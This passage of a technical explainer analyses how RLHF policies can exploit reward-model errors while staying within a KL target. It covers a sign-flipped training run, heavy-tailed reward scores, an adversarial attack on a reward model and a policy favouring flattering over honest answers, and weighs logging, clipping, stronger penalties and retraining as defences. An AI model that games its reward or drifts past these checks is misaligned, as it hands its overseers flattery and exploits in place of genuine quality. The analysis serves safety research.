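The policy could do the wrong thing even if every response stayed near the reference. The clearest case is the bug described in the first section, which reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty in one of Ziegler and colleagues' runs. They write that reversing the reward alone would usually have produced incoherent text.

The policy was in effect maximising −r(x,y) − β log[π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)], whose optimum is the reference reweighted by exp(−r/β) instead of exp(r/β). In the normal model, the two optima have the same KL for the same β. At 6 nats, the mean reward is 3.46 standard deviations below the reference mean with the flipped sign and 3.46 above it with the correct sign. A controller would hold either policy at its target equally well, so the KL curve would not distinguish them.

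Ziegler and colleagues called the result "not gibberish but maximally bad output". The penalty had kept the text fluent, as designed, which made the failure worse because the policy wrote explicit text well instead of producing useless, incoherent text. The researchers were asleep during the run and found the problem only when training had finished. They suggest letting any labeller halt a run, as workers at Toyota can stop a production line by pulling a cord.

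A reward model whose sign is correct overall can still have the wrong sign locally, so the difficulty remains. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on training image generators, compares two outputs under the best policy for a given β. The ratio of their probabilities is the ratio under the reference multiplied by exp[(difference in proxy reward)/β]. If the reference finds both equally likely, the proxy reward alone determines which one the policy prefers. Suppose an honest answer and a flattering one are equally likely under the reference, and the reward model wrongly scores the flattering one a unit higher. With a β of 0.29, the policy will prefer the flattering answer by a factor of about 31. If the reward model had instead scored the honest answer a unit higher, the policy would prefer that answer by the same factor, and the KL would be the same.

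The reference may also poorly imitate the people whose behaviour it learned. Cohen and colleagues prove that a policy and a group of trusted people can each have a small KL from the reference while the policy's KL from the people is infinite. Suppose the people would never give a certain harmful answer, but the reference gives it 1 per cent of the time. The people's KL from the reference is then 0.01 nats. A policy that gives the harmful answer 5 per cent of the time has a KL from the reference of 0.04 nats, well inside any target in use, but its KL from the people is infinite because they would never give that answer.

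## Do real reward models allow this, and which safeguards address it?

A policy can exploit a reward model under a KL target only if some improbable responses score very highly. Kwa and colleagues looked for such scores in two open reward models that had done reasonably well on the RewardBench benchmark: an OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B, and Starling 7B-alpha.

### How heavy are the tails?

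Both models scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. Starling also scored 16,000 responses from Llama 2 7B-chat, an ordinary chat model, each up to 133 tokens long.

| Reward model | Text scored | Shape of the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | random tokens | roughly normal, so light-tailed |
| Starling 7B-alpha | random tokens | heavier than normal; could be light- or heavy-tailed |
| Starling 7B-alpha | Llama's responses | roughly normal, so light-tailed |

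Kwa and colleagues tested for heavy tails with two main checks. They first compared the highest scores with those expected from an exponential distribution, which is the boundary between light and heavy tails. They also used the Hill estimator, which settles on a steady value if the scores follow a power law such as t⁻². On Llama's responses, the highest scores rose more slowly than an exponential distribution predicts, and the Hill estimator did not settle. On random tokens, a single outlier made the first check inconclusive. They give more weight to the Llama result because a chat model is a more realistic reference policy than a random token generator.

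They also searched directly for high-scoring inputs. The best one scored 2.24 with Starling, compared with an average of about −0.33 for Llama's responses. (The paper prints the sum with the wrong sign, but its result fits −0.33.) Llama gave this input a log-probability of about −1,340 nats, or −10 nats per token. A policy that produced it 1 per cent of the time and otherwise copied Llama would have a KL of 13.35 nats, and its average reward would rise by only 0.026. A policy with the same KL could raise the reward far more by giving only the best one in 630,000 of Llama's own responses.

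The input is a poor exploit only partly because of its low probability. Even if it were fluent text at 2 nats per token, using it 1 per cent of the time would require 2.6 nats of KL divergence for the same gain of 0.026. Under a fixed penalty, the input the search actually found would improve the objective only if β were below about 0.002.

These results are reassuring about the extreme case, in which proxy reward grows without limit while KL goes to zero, but less informative about moderately rare exploits. A sample of 16,000 responses will probably miss anything much rarer than one in 16,000 (about e⁻¹⁰), so it would not contain the e⁻⁴⁰ exploit from the previous section. The search could reach less probable text, but Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that it covered only part of a space of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ sequences and that heavier tails could exist elsewhere.

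They also measured the reward, not its error. A light-tailed reward suggests a light-tailed error, although utility and error could in principle both be heavy-tailed and cancel out. Even if the error is light-tailed, a single isolated exploit or errors that depend on quality can still reduce true reward, as the previous section explained.

### Newer reward models and attacks

Both those reward models are small and old by 2026 standards. Zhang and colleagues write that the scores of commonly used open reward models still often look light-tailed on the kinds of prompts the models were trained for. They also trained a small reward model of their own on a public set of human comparisons, and its scores looked close to normally distributed.

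By contrast, an adversarial attack on Skywork-Reward-V2, a newer 8-billion-parameter reward model, produced scores with a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution, even with a KL penalty. As the policy moved away from its reference, its score from Skywork-Reward-V2 kept rising, but its score from a separate reward model rose and then fell. The attack came from earlier work in which nonsensical text received high scores. The set-up was deliberately unlike ordinary RLHF, so the test shows that the reward model has a weakness but not how often it would arise in normal training.

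These results suggest that the tail of a reward model's score distribution depends on the text being scored. Starling's scores were distributed differently on random tokens than on a chat model's responses, and an attack can find text that neither sample contains. A developer would therefore have to measure the tail for each pair of reward model and reference policy, and again as the policy changed.

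### Exploits in training runs

A few examples from earlier sections come from real training, but most are broad failures, such as Ziegler and colleagues' summarisers, which copied most of their sentences. The visual-spatial study is closer to narrow exploitation because only some responses earned the length reward by repeating empty formatting tags. To show that such an exploit had escaped a KL target, a report would need to include the frequency and log-ratios of the exploiting responses as well as the average KL.

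Even the definition of reward hacking can exclude narrow cases. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines it as optimising a proxy that correlates with true reward on a base policy's behaviour, with the result that true reward falls below the base policy's level. In one of its examples, the proxy for short commutes is average traffic speed, and the base policy is typical human driving.

This definition gives a clear threshold for overall failure, but a policy can exploit a reward model often without crossing it. In the previous section's example, the policy that gave a worthless exploit 15 per cent of the time still had an average true reward of 0.65, above the reference policy's average of zero, so it would not be reward hacking under this definition. A good correlation on the base policy's responses doesn't rule out such an exploit either, because a response with a probability of e⁻⁴⁰ has practically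 no effect on the correlation.

### Logging by prompt and by quantile

Logging the distributions of log-ratios and scores, as well as their averages, is the safeguard that adds the least computation, because training already computes both values for every response.

In the normal model at 6 nats, log-ratios have a standard deviation of about 3.5, and the largest in a batch of 1,024 responses is typically about 17 nats. The e⁻⁴⁰ exploit, used once in a thousand responses, barely changes the batch average, but its log-ratio of 33 would be obvious to anyone who checked the largest values. An exploit that scores 15 would also stand out among the rewards, because the best ordinary response in the batch would score about 7.

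Averaging the log-ratio by prompt helps when the drift is concentrated in certain prompts. In this model, a log-ratio of 12 nats is not unusual for a single response, but it is unusual as an average over eight responses to one prompt, because the standard error of that average is only about 1.2 nats. A high KL on a prompt doesn't necessarily mean the policy is exploiting the reward model there, since the best policy also moves further on prompts where responses differ more in quality. Someone has to read the outputs to tell the two cases apart.

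The upper quantiles do not reveal every exploit. With the stock reply from the previous section, every log-ratio is 6 nats, so none looks extreme. Logging the standard deviation too would show the unusual lack of spread. For a long conversation, logging KL by token position would show the early jump when a policy forces a lasting change, such as the silence in Cohen and colleagues' experiment.

Logging works well alongside a KL controller because it does not change the training objective, but this means it does not stop an exploit unless a person or an automatic rule responds. It also misses errors in ordinary-looking text. For example, if an honest answer and a flattering one are equally likely under the reference model, a policy that always chooses the flattering one has a log-ratio of only 0.69 nats. Real log-ratios may have a longer tail than the normal model even without an exploit,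 which would make outliers harder to interpret.

### Bounding the reward

Clipping caps each response's score, so an exploit's rarity cannot be offset by an enormous reward. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart. The cap has to be low enough to remove the incentive to use the exploit but high enough that scores still reflect real differences in quality.

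In the normal model at 6 nats, β is 0.29 and the best policy's ordinary responses average 3.46. If β stays there, an exploit takes over half of all responses once its score reaches β · (log(1/q) + 6), where q is its probability under the reference:

| Probability of the exploit under the reference | Score at which it takes over half of responses | Share of the best policy's ordinary responses above that score |
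|---|---|---|
| e⁻⁴⁰ | 13.3 | practically none |
| e⁻²⁰ | 7.5 | 0.003% |
| e⁻¹⁰ | 4.6 | 12% |

A ceiling of 10 would therefore block the rarest exploit while erasing differences among very few good responses. Blocking the most common of the three would require a ceiling below 4.6, which would erase differences among more than 12 per cent of good responses. Clipping is most useful against exploits that are very unlikely and have extreme scores.

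GRPO partly clips rewards by dividing them by the standard deviation within each group. This limits a response's normalised reward to √(G − 1) in a group of G, or about 2.6 in a group of eight, however high its raw score. But an outlier also shrinks the differences between the other rewards. If one response in a group of eight scores 1,000 and the others score near zero, the standard deviation is about 330, so a one-point difference between two of the others becomes about 0.003. Clipping the raw scores before normalising them avoids this.

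The ceiling must apply to the reward for each response, not only to the average. Kwa and colleagues consider an objective that bounds the average reward, for example by passing that average through an S-shaped function, and then subtracts the KL. If the individual scores are heavy-tailed, a policy can get almost all the available reward from a few extreme responses while keeping its KL close to zero. The near-optimal policies are then about as useful as the reference model.

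Clipping does the most harm when large rewards are real. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading system, which would have no reason to account for very large gains or losses if its rewards were clipped. Clipping can also be harmless, as in reinforcement learning on Atari games, where researchers routinely limit changes in score to between −1 and 1. A reward model's score is only a proxy, so an extreme score probably reflects error in the model more than the quality of the response.

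Reward clipping can run alongside a KL controller, but if most responses reach the ceiling, the saturation problem from the fourth section returns and β needs a lower limit. Clipping also doesn't prevent exploits that score below the ceiling.

### Penalties that weigh large ratios more heavily

The KL penalty uses the logarithm of the policy-to-reference ratio, so making a response a billion times more likely adds only about 21 nats to its log-ratio. A chi-squared penalty uses the ratio itself. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, define the divergence as

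D = ½ Σ ρ(y|x) · [π(y|x)/ρ(y|x) − 1]².

Apart from a constant and the factor of one half, this is the average ratio π/ρ over the policy's responses. The Rényi divergence of order 2, one of the family from the previous section, is the logarithm of that average. As the order approaches 1, the Rényi divergence becomes the KL. Higher orders give more weight to large ratios.

The measures rank the earlier examples very differently:

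| What the policy does | KL (nats) | Rényi divergence of order 2 (nats) | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best 6-nat policy in the normal model | 6 | 12 | 160,000 |
| Always gives a 1-in-400 stock reply | 6 | 6 | 400 |
| Gives the e⁻⁴⁰ exploit 1% of the time | 0.34 | 30.8 | 2.4 × 10¹³ |
| Prefers a flattering answer to an equally likely honest one by 31 to 1 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 1.9 |

The rare exploit has the lowest divergence of the four under KL but by far the highest under the other two measures. A limit on the average ratio that still allowed the first policy would restrict the exploit to less than one response in a million, whereas a 6-nat KL limit would allow it in 16 per cent of responses. The stock reply and the flattering answer would fall well within the average-ratio limit. That limit would even allow the policy always to give a reply that the reference gives once in 160,000 attempts,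 which a 6-nat KL limit would forbid.

Huang and colleagues explain why the ratio is a useful quantity to limit: it indicates how well a reward model's accuracy on reference responses carries over to the policy's responses. A standard inequality makes this precise. The average size of the error under the policy is at most

√(average ratio × mean squared error under the reference).

For example, a policy that gives only the reference's best 1 per cent of responses has an average ratio of 100, so its average error is at most ten times the root-mean-square error under the reference. At a ratio of 160,000, the bound rises to 400 times that error, so a useful guarantee requires a tight limit on the ratio.

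The type of penalty also affects how much the optimal policy can favor a response. If rewards span a range R, the best policy under a KL penalty can multiply a response's probability by up to about exp(R/β). Adding a chi-squared term reduces this limit to roughly 1 + R/β. With a range of 10 and a β of 0.5, the limit falls from about 500 million to 21. Even if an exploit with a reference probability of e⁻⁴⁰ scored a billion, the chi-squared term would keep it to at most about one response in 100 million.

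Huang and colleagues apply this idea to a fixed set of human comparisons by modifying Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), one of the direct alignment algorithms described in the fifth section. They prove that the number of comparisons the method needs to match another policy depends on that policy's average ratio. For ordinary DPO, the number can depend on the worst ratio of any policy the model could represent. They also construct an example in which no value of β works well for DPO, because every value allows overoptimization or restrains the policy too much. These guarantees do not automatically apply to PPO, which keeps sampling new responses.

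Zhang and colleagues tested Rényi penalties in online training with GRPO. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, using a smaller reward model as the proxy and a stronger one as the gold standard. To create heavy tails without changing how the proxy ranked responses, they raised the size of each score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and kept its sign. Under the 8th power, a score of 2 becomes 256 and a score of 4 becomes 65,536.

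On these heavy-tailed rewards with a KL penalty, gold reward rose and then collapsed, while proxy reward generally kept rising. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, gold reward usually rose and then levelled off. Adding random heavy-tailed noise to the rewards gave the same pattern. In the attack on the 8-billion-parameter reward model, penalties of orders 2 and 4 also made the upper tail lighter and kept the separate reward model's score from falling.

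These comparisons may overstate the advantage of the Rényi penalties, because every run in the main experiment used the same β of 1. A Rényi divergence of order 2 or more is never smaller than the KL, so the same β restrains the policy more strongly than it would with a KL penalty. A fairer test would also tune β for the KL penalty, or use a controller to bring the runs to similar KL values.

A large-ratio penalty can run alongside a KL controller. Huang and colleagues' objective sums KL and chi-squared penalties, and a controller could adjust the KL coefficient while the chi-squared coefficient stayed fixed. Controlling the average ratio itself would be much harder. In the normal model at 6 nats, half of that average comes from responses that occur about once in 3,800 samples, so a batch of 1,024 would usually underestimate it seriously. Clipping the log-ratios would hide the responses that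 this penalty should restrain.

### Retraining the reward model

Clipping and stronger penalties reduce what the policy gains from an exploit, but they don't correct the reward model's error. Training the reward model on new human judgements of the current policy's outputs can correct it. Huang and colleagues cite evidence that such online feedback reduces overoptimization, but add that collecting it is costly and often impractical.

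Retraining the reward model corrects an exploit only if labellers see it. If 0.1 per cent of responses contain the exploit and labellers judge 1,000 responses chosen at random, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of them contains it. Using logged scores to choose the responses can improve those odds. If all the exploiting responses are in the top 1 per cent by score, one in ten responses in that group contains the exploit, and the chance that a random 50 of them include none is only about 0.5 per cent. Choosing responses with large log-ratios could help in the same way. The sample should still include ordinary responses, because the reward model also has to stay accurate on them.

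Retraining the reward model works well with KL control, provided someone rechecks the KL target after each round, since some of the existing divergence may no longer increase the reward. The controller can slow the policy's movement between rounds, which gives labellers time to label its new outputs. Retraining still misses errors that labellers share. If they mistake copying for accuracy, more labels will only reinforce that mistake in the reward model.

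### Correcting the reward instead of limiting the policy

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, object to relying on a KL limit at all. They argue that if the proxy reward is wrong, keeping the policy closer to the reference model reduces the damage, but training still maximises the wrong thing. They call the limit "a last-resort hedge" and prefer to correct the reward during training.

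Their method assumes that the true scores for a prompt could differ from the proxy scores by a total of at most δ. For each possible set of true scores, the policy's regret is the amount by which the best policy for those scores would beat it. The method minimises the largest possible regret. In the exact solution for one prompt, the top-scoring response gets the highest probability. As δ grows, more responses get some probability, and the probabilities become more equal. For three responses with proxy scores of 1, 0.8 and 0, the policy always gives the first when δ is 0.1. When δ is 1, it splits its probability 60 to 40 between the first two. When δ is 5, it gives the three responses 41, 37 and 21 per cent.

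In practice, the method adds a bonus to the rewards and leaves the rest of GRPO unchanged. Wang and colleagues tested it on a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, averaging five seeds and judging the results with a separate reward model:

| Method | Highest held-out reward | KL at that point (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Regret method, with δ growing with KL | 1.43 | 32 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 39 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 27 |
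| BSPO | 0.96 | 42 |
| Robust method based on worst-case reward | 0.79 | 33 |

The regret method did best, and BSPO, which restricts the policy to familiar responses, did worse than plain PPO. The main comparison includes no method with an explicit KL penalty, so it doesn't show whether correcting the reward works better than a KL controller. Wang and colleagues also report that policies trained with any of the methods could deteriorate after moving too far from the starting policy, so there was a reason to limit drift even with the corrected reward.

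A KL limit has the advantage of requiring only the two policies' probabilities, while the regret method requires an estimate of how wrong the proxy might be. Wang and colleagues get their first estimate by comparing the proxy with a stronger reward model on a small set of prompts, and they also use a stronger model to tune the remaining settings. A developer who has a reliable stronger model could also use it to choose a KL target or decide when to stop training.

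Wang and colleagues' own method relies on KL as well. They increase δ as a prompt's KL grows, because reward errors are likely to grow as the policy moves away from the reference. They justify this with a bound that holds for any positive number λ:

average error under π ≤ (1/λ) · [KL(π‖ρ) + log E_ρ exp(λ · error)],

where error means the absolute difference between proxy and true reward, and E_ρ is an average over the reference policy's responses. The bound also describes what a KL limit can guarantee. Suppose the only error is an overestimate of 15 on an exploit with a reference probability of e⁻⁴⁰. With the best choice of λ, the bound limits the average error at 6 nats to about 2.4. If the errors are heavy-tailed, the last term is infinite for every λ, and the bound guarantees nothing. A developer can therefore apply a KL limit without knowing anything about the errors, but how much protection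 it gives still depends on them.

The regret correction is also weak against a single extreme exploit. If the scores in the three-response example were 50, 0.8 and 0, and the first response were worthless, the exact solution would still give that response all the probability until δ exceeded 49.2, and two-thirds of it even when δ was 100. In the practical version, δ grows with KL, so it may eventually become large enough to matter. But the theorem that favours this method over the worst-case one assumes that the proxy ranks responses correctly, and exploits violate that assumption.

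The regret method can run alongside a KL controller, since the regret method changes the reward and the controller changes the strength of the penalty. Neither can reverse a mistaken preference. If the proxy scores a flattering answer one unit above an equally likely honest one, a KL penalty with a β of 0.29 leaves the honest answer with 3 per cent of the probability. With the regret method, the honest answer gets 25 per cent when δ is 2 and close to half when δ is very large, but never more than half. Making the policy prefer the honest answer requires new evidence that it is better.
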